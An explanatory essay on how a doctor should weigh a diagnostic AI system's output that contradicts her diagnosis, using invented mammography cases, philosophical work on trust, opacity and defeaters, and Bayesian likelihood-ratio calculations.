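# When a doctor and a diagnostic AI system disagree: the justification for keeping or changing a diagnosis

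## What a diagnostic disagreement between doctor and AI consists of

A diagnostic AI system is software that takes patient data, such as an image or a case history, and gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk score or a flag. In cancer care, radiologists use such systems on scans, pathologists on tissue slides and dermatologists on photographs of skin. Sometimes the output contradicts the doctor's diagnosis, and she has to work out whether to keep it. "Disagreement" is a slightly awkward word for this, because software holds no opinions. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses the word only to mean that the output diverges from the course of action the clinician prefers, and does not treat the system as an agent.

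These cases matter because a system that agreed with the doctor on every patient would be exactly as accurate as she is. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that an algorithm can therefore outperform a physician only by conflicting with her judgment, and that physicians do not know how to take in information that conflicts with what they already believe. Disagreement can also do harm, because a doctor may replace a right diagnosis with the system's wrong one.

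### A constructed case

In an invented case, a 52-year-old woman without symptoms has a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. It shows a small mass in the left breast, so the clinic calls her back for close-up views. A radiologist reads all the images, and the clinic also runs a diagnostic AI system on the original mammogram.

In version A, the radiologist judges the mass probably benign. She puts the chance of cancer at about 1% and plans to repeat the imaging in six months. The system gives the mass a high score and flags it as cancer.

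In version B, part of the edge of the mass looks irregular to her. She puts the chance of cancer at about 20% and wants a needle biopsy so that a pathologist can examine the tissue. The system gives the mass a low score and clears it.

Her wording comes from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging reports, which ties each category to a range of probabilities. "Probably benign" means a chance of cancer below 2%, and "suspicious" means a chance from 2% to 95%. The patient guide *Breast Cancer Testing* divides the suspicious range into three bands, 2% to 10%, 10% to 50% and 50% to 95%, with a possible biopsy in each. (*BI-RADS v2025*, by Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), reviews a newer edition of the standard.) Because the two categories meet at 2%, a doctor who puts the chance of cancer at 1% and a colleague who puts it at 3% would write labels that sound like opposites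 while holding nearly the same view of the patient.

### What the system returns

To produce the flag in version A, a model trained on earlier images first gives the mammogram a numerical score. The software then attaches a label such as "suspicious" to any score that reaches a threshold someone has chosen.

A diagnostic AI system may return much more than a label. In March 2026 the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared version 1.2 of Lunit INSIGHT DBT, which analyses digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. For each suspicious lesion it gives the type, location, outline and a score. It also scores the whole examination and grades the level of abnormality, and can fill in a draft report from these results. A month later the FDA (2026) cleared the same company's product for ordinary mammograms, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which colours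 suspicious areas with a heat map and gives each breast a score. General-purpose chatbots answer in prose. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes people who consult a chatbot about a skin lesion and receive a polished explanation with the answer.

The products also differ in when physicians see the output. Physicians are meant to look at the MMG product's output after finishing their own first read, whereas they use the DBT product while reading. A radiologist who sees the marks from the start may never form a view of her own that they could contradict.

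Three quantities describe how well such a system performs and what its flags mean. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of a group that has the disease. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, and the DBT product lets clinicians choose among three. Lunit tested them on 3,277 examinations from US institutions, with these results (the last two columns follow by subtraction):

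| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, per 1,000 exams with cancer | Flagged, per 1,000 exams without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 91.11% | 77.62% | 89 | 224 |
| 0.3 | 88.38% | 83.68% | 116 | 163 |
| 0.6 | 81.48% | 93.44% | 185 | 66 |

Suppose the mass in version A scores 0.4 on this scale. At a threshold of 0.1 or 0.3, the software flags it, and the radiologist faces a disagreement. At 0.6, the same software does not flag the mass in the same image, and the disagreement disappears. A doctor who sees only the label may therefore misjudge how far the output is from her own view, and she could judge this better if she also saw the score and threshold. The FDA document describes the score as indicating the likelihood of malignancy, but a score of 0.4 does not necessarily mean a 40% chance of cancer.

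The share of flags that are false alarms depends on prevalence. If one screened woman in a hundred has cancer, false flags outnumber true ones at all three settings because so many more of the women are healthy.

### Being right, being justified and acting

The tissue in the breast determines whether the radiologist or the system is right. The radiologist's belief is justified if her evidence supports it well, even if it turns out to be false. If her 1% in version A is accurate, one in every hundred such patients has cancer. In that patient, the system's flag is correct and the radiologist is mistaken, though she may have read the images as well as anyone could. A careless reader who calls every mass benign will be right about most of them without being justified in any of those diagnoses.

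The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes responding reasonably to new information from ending up with a reasonable belief. Suppose the radiologist in version A had skimmed the close-up views, and a careful reading would have put the chance of cancer at 15%. When the flag appears, she raises her estimate from 1% to a few percent. That is a reasonable response to the flag, but her new estimate is still poor because it rests on a bad first reading, which the flag did not correct.

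What the radiologist should do is a separate matter. The encyclopedia describes a doctor who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient, and whose colleagues all agree that it is a close call. The doctor can suspend judgment on which is better, but she can't avoid acting, because every day she spends investigating is a day the patient goes without surgery. Similarly, the radiologist can be undecided about the mass, but she still either orders the biopsy or doesn't.

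Belief and action can come apart in both versions of the case. Call the probability of disease above which a further step is worth its harms the action threshold, and suppose that for a biopsy it lies at 2%, where "suspicious" begins. If the flag in version A moves the radiologist from 1% to 3%, she still believes, with 97% confidence, that the mass is benign. She should now order the biopsy all the same. If the low score in version B moves her from 20% to 5%, she has changed her mind a good deal and should do exactly what she had planned. (How far the output ought to move her depends on the error rates of the system and on where she started; these figures are only for illustration.)

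The consequences of a mistake also belong to the question of what to do. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) presents a case much like version A as a routine encounter: an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst, and an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it, which means acting on one's own diagnosis despite the contradictory output, obliges the doctor to document and justify the decision to forgo a biopsy. If the flag was correct, the patient's diagnosis is delayed and the doctor faces liability. In version B the risks are reversed. Overriding the system may lead to a needless biopsy, while deference, which means adopting the system's diagnosis because the system gave it, may leave a cancer in place.

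A doctor can consider the harm each possible error would do without changing their view of which diagnosis is more likely. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma imagine a 68-year-old whose physician suspects a stomach or bowel complaint and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI system flags a probable cardiac event and advises admission. The physician could still think the digestive explanation more likely and admit the patient anyway, because sending home someone with a heart problem would be much worse than admitting someone with a digestive one.

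Manufacturers' labels mainly cover how doctors should act on a system's output. The regulatory record reproduced by Innolitics for Transpara, another breast imaging system, includes a warning not to base patient management decisions solely on its analysis. A radiologist can follow that warning fully and still not know how much the output should change what she believes.

The doctor can keep her diagnosis with full confidence, keep it with less confidence, suspend judgment on whether the mass is benign, or change the diagnosis. Whichever she chooses, she can also gather more evidence by looking again at the edge of the mass, fetching an older mammogram, or adding an ultrasound. Pozzi and colleagues add two more options, which are to repeat the diagnostic process to test its reliability and to revise the assessment of grade or stage while keeping the diagnosis of disease.

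### Two ways for new information to count against a diagnosis

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification, a defeater is information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, drawing on the philosopher John Pollock, distinguishes two main types, and the difference affects what the radiologist should do next.

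A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a belief is false. For example, someone who believes she sees a sheep in a field has a rebutting defeater if the owner tells her he keeps no sheep there. If the system is reasonably accurate, the flag in version A is also a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the mass is cancer and not benign.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's grounds for a belief do not support it, whether or not the belief is true. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer evidence that they are. Suppose the radiologist called the mass benign because its edge looked smooth, and a technician then tells her that the patient moved during the close-up views. Blur from movement can make an irregular edge look smooth. The movement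 is not evidence of cancer, but it removes her reason for ruling cancer out, and the remedy is to take the pictures again.

The same output can be some evidence of cancer and also a reason for the doctor to doubt how well she examined the image. The heat map in version A is both if it covers a stretch of the edge that she passed over quickly. A score alone gives her much less reason for that doubt.

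Defeat also comes in degrees. A weak defeater makes a belief somewhat less justified, even when the belief is true. If the flag in version A is a false alarm, the radiologist's diagnosis was right, but she has less reason to be confident in it until she learns that the flag was false. A defeater can itself be defeated. Lunit INSIGHT DBT was already compatible with Hologic and GE machines when version 1.2 added compatibility with Siemens and Fujifilm. If a radiologist discovered that a flag came from software nobody had tested on her clinic's make of scanner, this would undercut the flag, and her first diagnosis would regain much of the support it had lost.

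### Where the disagreement comes from

Two parties can reach different conclusions because they have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritise different outcomes. Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response depends on which of these reasons explains the disagreement, and they therefore criticise rules that settle every disagreement in the same way.

In their hypothetical example, which clinicians helped to draft, a 75-year-old patient with kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in a minor artery of the lung. An AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing. The physician, Dr Parker, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

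The doctor and the system may have different evidence. PE-TER works mainly from the CT scan, while Dr Parker has also seen that the patient is stable and heard that they worry about bleeding because of earlier bad experiences with these drugs. In the breast case, the radiologist has close-up views that the system never received. She might also find an older mammogram from another hospital that shows the same mass at the same size. The flag should then trouble her less, because the system produced it without that relevant evidence. The FDA clearance for the MMG product allows for this, describing clinical judgment as including other relevant information from the image or the patient's history. Extra information helps only if it bears on the diagnosis. Knowing that the patient is a cheerful non-smoker would give the radiologist information the system lacked, but it would barely help her assess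 the mass.

The doctor and the system may instead have the same evidence but weigh it differently. If PE-TER has the record of past bleeding, the disagreement is about how heavily that record should count against the danger of the clot. In the breast case, the radiologist may give more weight to the regular overall shape of the mass than to a short stretch of uneven edge, while the system's score reflects the opposite weighting. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more kinds of evidence a system can process, the harder it becomes for the doctor to see how much each factor counted. So the radiologist may have trouble telling whether the system lacked her evidence or had it and gave it little weight, and her next step depends on which it was.

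Differences of value are the hardest to spot, because they can look like differences about fact. PE-TER's and Dr Parker's recommendations are both cautious, but one guards against another clot and the other against a bleed. In breast imaging, choosing a threshold involves a value judgment. A clinic that runs the DBT product at a threshold of 0.1 rather than 0.6 accepts 158 more false flags per 1,000 healthy examinations to miss 96 fewer cancers per 1,000 examinations with cancer. A radiologist who thinks that is too many false flags will reject many flags without disputing any facts about the patients' breasts. More imaging would not resolve her disagreement with the clinic. They would have to discuss how much harm from needless biopsies is worth accepting for one earlier diagnosis, and patients have a say in that.

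Whether the mass is cancer is a question of fact, and a pathologist can usually settle it. Pozzi and colleagues stress that doctor and system may both be wrong, or both partly right, but if one says the mass is cancer and the other says it isn't, one of them must be correct. Borderline cases are the exception. Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, counts as non-invasive cancer in Lunit's test data. A doctor who reserved the word "cancer" for invasive disease could seem to contradict the system's flag when she was only using the word differently.

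Grade, which describes how abnormal the cancer cells look, has more than two values. If a doctor assigns the lowest of three grades and a system assigns the highest, both may be wrong, because the correct grade may be the middle one. The doctor can also partly defer to the system by moving up one grade. Some apparent disagreements about severity are not real ones. Lunit tells users of its mammography software that the score indicates how likely a lesion is to be cancerous, not how severe it is or how treatment will turn out. A radiologist can therefore accept a very high score and still think that the cancer, if there is one, is at an early stage.

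The idea of a single correct answer is weaker still for treatment. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy makes good sense for a diagnosis but applies less well to a recommendation about what to do. Dr Parker could compromise on a short course of anticoagulants, which takes PE-TER's output seriously without following it. The radiologist has no such compromise about the mass, which is either malignant or not, although she can be unsure which. Once the pathologist has confirmed a cancer, two patients with the same tumour can still choose different treatments without either necessarily making a mistake.

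## What justifies trusting an AI system whose workings the doctor cannot inspect

The radiologist in version A, who thinks the breast mass is benign, can see the flag, the score and the marked area on the image, but she can't find out how the software got from the image to the score. Philosophers call this opacity. Trade secrecy and lack of technical training can both cause it, but the software itself is a cause that is harder to remove. As *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) points out, diagnostic models often contain millions of numerical weights, and a doctor who examined them would learn nothing about why a particular image got a particular score. She therefore needs some other reason to rely on the flag if it is to count against her own reading.

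### Trust and reliance

People may mean different things when they speak of trusting a doctor and trusting a machine. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) uses two cases to show that a person can rely on someone without trusting them. A thief has watched a homeowner leave her house at nine every Monday, and he relies on her doing so again so that he can burgle it. A man in chronic pain relies on his family doctor of fifteen years, but he also trusts her and is confident that she will help him.

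Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in several ways. On some accounts, people who trust someone must believe that she has goodwill toward them or cares about their interests. On others, they must believe that she *ought* to do what they are counting on her to do, so that she is to blame if she doesn't try. Software has no motives, and when it misses a cancer, people blame its designers, the clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that an AI system can be reliable but not trustworthy, and he compares trusting one to trusting the sun to rise.

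Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, object that this assumes trust is a relation between humans. On their account, to trust a medical AI system is to rely on it with little monitoring or control of whatever makes it trustworthy. A radiologist who relies on the system but keeps comparing its flags with biopsy results does not trust it in this sense until she stops checking. The definition does not settle whether she would be right to stop.

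For the mass in version A, the radiologist needs only to know whether the flag is good evidence. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, discuss this as epistemic trust, which means relying on a source for what to believe because you think it is reliable on the matter. The source doesn't need goodwill, so a doctor can have this kind of trust in a thermometer. Hatherley could accept all of this and call it well-founded reliance instead of trust.

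### The Validation View and the Explanation View

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out two answers to the question of when a clinician may use an opaque output:

- **Validation View:** if a black-box device has passed validation by the standards used for the safety and reliability of medical drugs and devices, a clinician is justified in using its output in decision-making.
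- **Explanation View:** a clinician is justified in using a black-box output only if she is offered a post hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it. (A post hoc explanation comes from a further method applied to the finished model, such as a heat map of the image.)

On the Validation View, testing is enough to justify trusting a system, while on the Explanation View, trust is justified only if there is an explanation. Supporters of the Explanation View can also require testing, and supporters of the Validation View can still welcome explanations. The two views conflict only over a system that has passed its tests but comes with no explanation.

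Defenders of the Validation View compare AI systems to drugs. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, have shown that the medicines work. These defenders argue that if this is acceptable for drugs, it should be acceptable for software. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison for medical outcomes, since medicine already has many gaps in explanation.

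The analogy does show that not knowing how something works doesn't by itself make using it unjustified. It is less convincing as a defence of the products that doctors actually have. Lunit's figures for its breast imaging software, quoted earlier, measure how often the software classified an examination correctly. They don't measure whether women live longer or avoid needless surgery when their radiologists use it, which a drug trial can do. The defenders whom Holm quotes also want proof that outcomes improve, along with rigorous validation across many populations. A regulator can therefore clear a product that has not met the Validation View's standard of testing.

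Software also has a way to fail that a tablet lacks. The tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while the software has to work on whatever images the local scanner produces. (Patients differ in how they respond to drugs as well, so the contrast is one of degree.)

When doctor and system disagree, a more important difference is that the radiologist who accepts the flag in version A has to give up a belief about her patient, while a doctor who prescribes a drug with an unknown mechanism does not. A laboratory test is a closer comparison, because a blood result can contradict a doctor's impression and she may act on it without being able to explain the chemistry. But she usually knows which substance the test measures, whereas the radiologist doesn't know which features raised the score for the mass.

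Holm defends the Explanation View, mainly by appealing to shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient deliberate together using shared information. In an example he borrows from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts removal of both breasts first and lists the expected side effects. Her clinician can tell her that the system is very accurate, but can't tell her why this operation is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm thinks that accuracy alone doesn't justify deferring to the system in this decision. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* raises the related worry that respect for a person may require giving her reasons she could follow and evaluate, which the processing inside a black box arguably can't supply.

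Holm allows that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system simply because of its validated accuracy, and he asks for more only where the principles of shared decision-making apply. His argument therefore does little to weaken the Validation View on what to believe about the mass, because the patient's values have no bearing on whether it is malignant. Those values do matter in deciding whether to have a biopsy, but the radiologist can give a reason for one that the patient can weigh without explaining the output. She can say that software which catches about nine in ten cancers has flagged this spot, although she sees nothing worrying there herself. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that physicians must be able to explain what the recommended treatment options would mean for the patient, but need not explain the algorithm.

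### Computational reliabilism

The Validation View does not explain why testing justifies a belief, or what kind of testing does so. Durán and Jongsma answer with computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Formanek first developed for computer simulations. It is based on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Good eyesight in daylight is such a process, even for people who know nothing about the retina.

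Durán's working definition in *Beyond transparency* (2025) is that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. This means a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, not just a good past record. In Durán and Jongsma's example, a system called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses, and hospital staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right because dose-AI is reliable.

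Overall accuracy is too loose a standard for trusting an AI system in cancer screening. If one screened woman in a hundred has cancer, a program that cleared everybody would be right 99% of the time and would never find a tumour. A doctor therefore needs to know separately how reliable the system is when it flags cancer and when it gives the all-clear.

Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so the theory relies on reliability indicators, which are signs that people built, tested and used the system well. Durán and Jongsma adopt four of these indicators. The last column of the table below applies them to a hospital.

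| Indicator | What it involves | Who is placed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing the system's results with known solutions and with observed data | The manufacturer, regulators, and hospitals with enough confirmed diagnoses of their own |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it | The manufacturer, and outside researchers with access to the model |
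| History of successful and unsuccessful implementations | Asking how the methods of design, coding and use have fared before | Software engineers and regulators |
| Expert knowledge | Judging the design, the data and the outputs against what specialists know | Clinicians working with developers, and the treating doctor for her own cases |

Durán and Jongsma treat transparency as a further indicator, but they deny that it can solve the problem of opacity on its own. A second program meant to show how the first one works may be just as opaque, and the doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program.

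High accuracy alone does not justify trusting an AI system. Durán's example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify the people in more than 1,850 identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which they took as a sign that overfitting did not explain the first result. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal from their face, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the network connected facial features to either.

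Doctors have more reason to trust a cancer-detection system if the labels on its training images came from pathologists' findings. If its developers instead labelled an image "suspicious" whenever an earlier radiologist had called it that, high accuracy would show that the system is good at predicting what radiologists find suspicious. Its flag should then count for less with a radiologist who has already looked at a mass carefully and found nothing suspicious.

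Durán's definition also has an odd consequence. Suppose one radiologist has read the test results for a piece of software, while another found it on her workstation this morning and knows nothing about it. If the software is reliable, the definition makes both of them justified in believing its flags. Yet the second radiologist hardly seems justified in dropping a careful diagnosis because an unfamiliar program disagrees. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) offers a more cautious wording, in which reliability gives the user "defeasible reasons" to treat outputs as inputs to action and further deliberation. A defeater, such as the untested scanner described earlier, can cancel these reasons. On this wording, the second radiologist has a reason to consider the flag, but the flag does not settle the diagnosis.

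Even so, the doctor can only weigh reasons that she has. She can't gather much of the evidence in the table herself while a patient is waiting, and Durán concedes that human limits restrict access to some indicators. Someone has to collect the evidence and give it to her. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* treats this as a practical remedy, because information about a black box's reliability and performance can help users justify accepting or overriding its outputs.

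### Whether an opaque output can give a doctor knowledge

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor can have good evidence that a system is reliable and still not know that its output is true. In their case, an opaque AI system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return, and her doctor forms a belief based on the prediction.

Uni Nova's *Calculated risks* describes a program that the researcher Ming developed from the Geneva Cancer Registry's data on over 13,000 breast cancer patients. It predicts recurrence with nearly 85% accuracy, compared with about two-thirds for traditional statistical models. The prediction matters because patients at lower risk are eligible for less intensive therapy.

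Suppose that a system puts a patient's risk low, that her doctor believes it, and that the risk really is low. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The doctor can't see how the system arrived at the prediction.
2. The system may be malfunctioning, although his evidence is that it works reliably.
3. He can't check whether the prediction is correct.
4. The stakes for the patient are high.
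5. So, relative to his perspective, his belief could easily be false, and he is lucky that it is true.
6. Knowledge is incompatible with luck of this kind.
7. So he doesn't know that her risk is low.

The fifth step relies on a safety condition from epistemology, under which a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the minute it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, but that belief could easily have been false. Schmidt and colleagues defend a version they call Safety*, which they apply relative to the doctor's perspective. The doctor cannot tell a sound prediction from one caused by a malfunction.

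The usual reply to the first premise is that doctors constantly depend on people whose reasoning they can't inspect. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) stresses the similarity between human and AI opacity in a debate about AI in science. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* grants that an expert who recognises a lesion at a glance can't state the grounds of the recognition, and that medicine has always depended on such experts. But it argues that in clinical diagnosis a colleague's opacity differs from a model's, partly because a colleague can be questioned and held accountable. A doctor surprised by a pathology report can phone the pathologist and ask whether she considered another diagnosis. Opacity can't by itself prevent knowledge, since doctors do learn from pathology reports, but it does more damage when there is no one to question.

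Any instrument can malfunction, yet people still learn their temperature from thermometers. Durán accepts that reliable algorithms make mistakes and holds that they become unreliable only if the failures persist. But Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler argue in *Percentages and reasons* that the strange errors a black box occasionally makes put the physician in a "rationally irresolvable epistemic situation". The published error rate already includes any such errors that turned up among the test cases, but it doesn't cover those caused by a later fault, such as an update that corrupts the input data. A doctor who relies on the published rate after such a fault will be too confident.

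The third premise is much stronger for recurrence than for diagnosis. Nobody can check today whether a cancer will return in six years, though the doctor can notice if a low predicted risk seems inconsistent with a large tumour that has spread to the lymph nodes. Durán and Jongsma point out that physicians can verify an algorithm's diagnosis in many cases. The radiologist in version A can look at the mass again, add an ultrasound or order a biopsy. But in version B, if the system judges the mass benign and she therefore cancels the biopsy, there will be no tissue to examine, and she may learn of a mistake only when the mass has grown.

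A critic can answer the fourth premise with the earlier distinction between what to believe and what to do. High stakes are a reason to gather more evidence before withholding treatment, but they don't make the prediction less likely to be true. Some philosophers would object to this reply because they think a person knows something only if they are in a position to act on it, so the stakes can affect whether a doctor knows that the prediction is true.

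Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is about knowledge, and a doctor who disagrees with an AI system often needs only a justified belief, which can fall short of knowledge. The radiologist who orders a biopsy because the flag has raised the chance of cancer from 1% to 3% doesn't claim to know that the mass is malignant. Schmidt and colleagues' argument is strongest where a doctor would treat the output as final and no later test will correct it.

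### Average accuracy and the patient in the room

A published sensitivity is an average over the people in a test. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 women with breast cancer, 200 have dense breasts, in which normal tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. The software flags 142 of the 200 cancers in these women, or 71%, and 768 of the 800 cancers in the other women, or 96%. Its overall sensitivity is 91%. A radiologist who relies on that figure for a patient with dense breasts will think the software misses 9% of such cancers, when it misses 29%. An all-clear for this patient should reassure the radiologist much less than the 91% suggests.

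The best available figure for the software's accuracy comes from test cases that match the doctor's patient in the ways likely to affect the software. This group should be as narrow as possible while still being large enough to give a stable result. Each added detail, such as the patient's age, earlier surgery or make of scanner, leaves fewer cases to count, and a group that matched the patient in every respect would contain only that patient.

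A system's accuracy can depend on the scanner. Two machines can show the same tissue with different contrast and graininess, and a model trained on one machine's images may process those differences as if they were in the tissue. Accuracy can also vary with the patients. A system that performs well on women attending routine screening may do worse, or better, in a clinic for women who have already found a lump, because the tumours there tend to be larger. Ming's program learned from the patients of one Swiss registry. Treatment affects whether cancer returns, so the program's accuracy might not carry over to a country that treats breast cancer differently.

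A model can also become less accurate over time, even though nobody has altered it and the figures in its documentation stay the same. This can happen when a hospital replaces its scanners, starts inviting younger women for screening or adopts a new drug that makes recurrence rarer.

A local test can detect some of these problems, but it needs many patients. If a hospital ran the software on 50 of its own confirmed cancers and the software flagged 45, the observed sensitivity would be 90%, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. At one cancer per hundred women screened, collecting those 50 cases would take about 5,000 examinations, which is feasible for a hospital but hard for a single radiologist.

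IBM's Watson for Oncology, which analysed large amounts of data on cancer patients to produce diagnoses and treatments, illustrates how a system's reliability may depend on where it is used. Durán says it succeeded in the United States, although he also cites reports that IBM exaggerated many of its claims about the system. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma likewise contrast its reliability at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York with that at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Durán argues that a system may be only *locally* reliable, because the habits and assumptions of the people who build and maintain it suit one setting and not another.

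This evidence is limited because the low match rate measures only how often the AI system and the Danish oncologists disagreed, and the oncologists could in principle have been wrong in many of those cases. To find out, someone would have had to compare both sides' judgments with what later happened to the patients, or ask independent specialists to review the cases.

Before her first patient, a doctor in Copenhagen could still have found out that the system's reputation came from American hospitals, and asked whether anyone had tested it on Danish patients. After a few dozen patients, she and her colleagues could have counted the cases where they disagreed with the system and looked for a pattern. If most involved treatments that Danish guidelines rank differently, for instance, that would have pointed to the setting as the cause.

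She could not have learned any of this from one surprising output, because a single disagreement looks the same whether the system is wrong in one case out of fifty or in half of them. The system had not been tested locally and had a high rate of unexplained mismatches, so she had good reason to give its output little weight against a diagnosis that her own evidence supported well.

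## How far an AI result should move the doctor's probability of cancer

A doctor with good reason to rely on an AI system still has to decide how much one output should change her estimate of the probability of cancer. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer if she can supply numbers for the probability before the output and the strength of the output as evidence.

The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 20% chance of cancer is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

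odds after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the output is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* derives it from the test's error rates. It is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity) for a flag, and (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity for a clearance. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

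### The two versions of the breast case

Suppose the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the action threshold for a biopsy is still 2%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. The radiologist in version A starts with a 1% probability of cancer, which is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%.

Counting patients gives the same result. Among 10,000 women like this one, 100 have cancer, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 women who don't have cancer. So 90 of the 585 flagged women have cancer. The flag is probably a false alarm, but the radiologist should still order the biopsy.

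In version B she started at 20% and the system cleared the mass. A clearance has a likelihood ratio of 10/95, about 0.105, which lowers her probability of cancer to 2.6%. If the irregular edge had worried her more and she had started at 40%, she would end at 6.6%. Both figures are above the threshold.

| Case | Before | Output | After | Ratio needed to cross 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1% | Flag (18) | 15% | Above about 2 |
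| Version B | 20% | Clearance (0.105) | 2.6% | Below about 0.08 |
| Version B, more worried | 40% | Clearance (0.105) | 6.6% | Below about 0.03 |

The last column differs so much because the threshold is just above the doctor's starting probability in version A and far below it in version B. To lower her probability from 40% to under 2%, a system with a specificity of 95% would have to catch about 97% of cancers. A mediocre system can therefore give her good reason to add a biopsy, but not to drop one.

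The assumed accuracy is generous. Lunit's test figures, quoted earlier, give a flag a likelihood ratio of about 4 at the default threshold and about 12 at the strictest, which would raise the radiologist's probability of cancer in version A to 4% or 11%. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports a sensitivity of 67.1% and a specificity of 93.0% for a system working alone, a ratio of nearly 10. Any of these ratios would still make cancer probable enough for a biopsy.

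A flag's ratio is also an average over every score high enough to earn one. As Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, explain, a test has a ratio for each value or range of values as well as for "positive" and "negative". The difference can be very large. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran commercial software on Norwegian screening images with known outcomes. If the software had flagged the top 10% of scores, the study's counts imply that a flag would have had a ratio of about 8. Within that group, scores in the top 1% had a ratio of about 82, while scores between the top 3% and the top 10% had one of about 1.9. In version A, the first would take the radiologist from 1% to 45%, and the second would leave her just under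 2%, with the same flag on the screen. (Scores can serve as evidence in this way even if they don't match the actual chance of cancer.)

### Why the published ratio is usually the wrong one

The system's sensitivity is the share of *all* cancers that it flags. The radiologist in version A has already judged the mass benign, so she needs to know how often the system flags cancers that look benign to a radiologist, which are probably harder for software to detect too. The ratio she needs is the system's flag rate among women with cancer divided by its flag rate among women without cancer, counting only women whose masses she judged benign.

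Suppose the system catches only 50% of the cancers the doctor judged benign and still flags 5% of the cases without cancer. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 10, and a flag should raise her estimate of the probability of cancer to about 9% instead of 15%.

The false-alarm rate can also change. Published specificity covers all women without cancer, most of whom have no mass for the software to mark. If the software flagged 25% of the benign masses the doctor sees and 50% of the cancerous ones, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and her probability of cancer would end just below the biopsy threshold. Dependence between the two readings can therefore remove the case for a biopsy, but only if it is severe.

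Multiplying by the published ratio is correct if the two readings are conditionally independent. This means that among women with cancer, a miss by the radiologist does not make a miss by the software more likely, and the same is true of false alarms among women without cancer. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* states that for tuberculosis tests, the formula for independent tests leads to wrong inferences when the tests are dependent.

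In mammography, there is good evidence of dependence between AI scores and radiologists' readings. Hovda and colleagues separated cancers that radiologists had found at screening from interval cancers, which were found in the two years after screening had missed them. The top 10% of AI scores included 92.8% of the screen-detected cancers but only 38.2% of the interval cancers. The top 3% included 81.5% and 19.0%. A score in the top 3% has a likelihood ratio of about 27 for all cancers, but about 8 for interval cancers alone.

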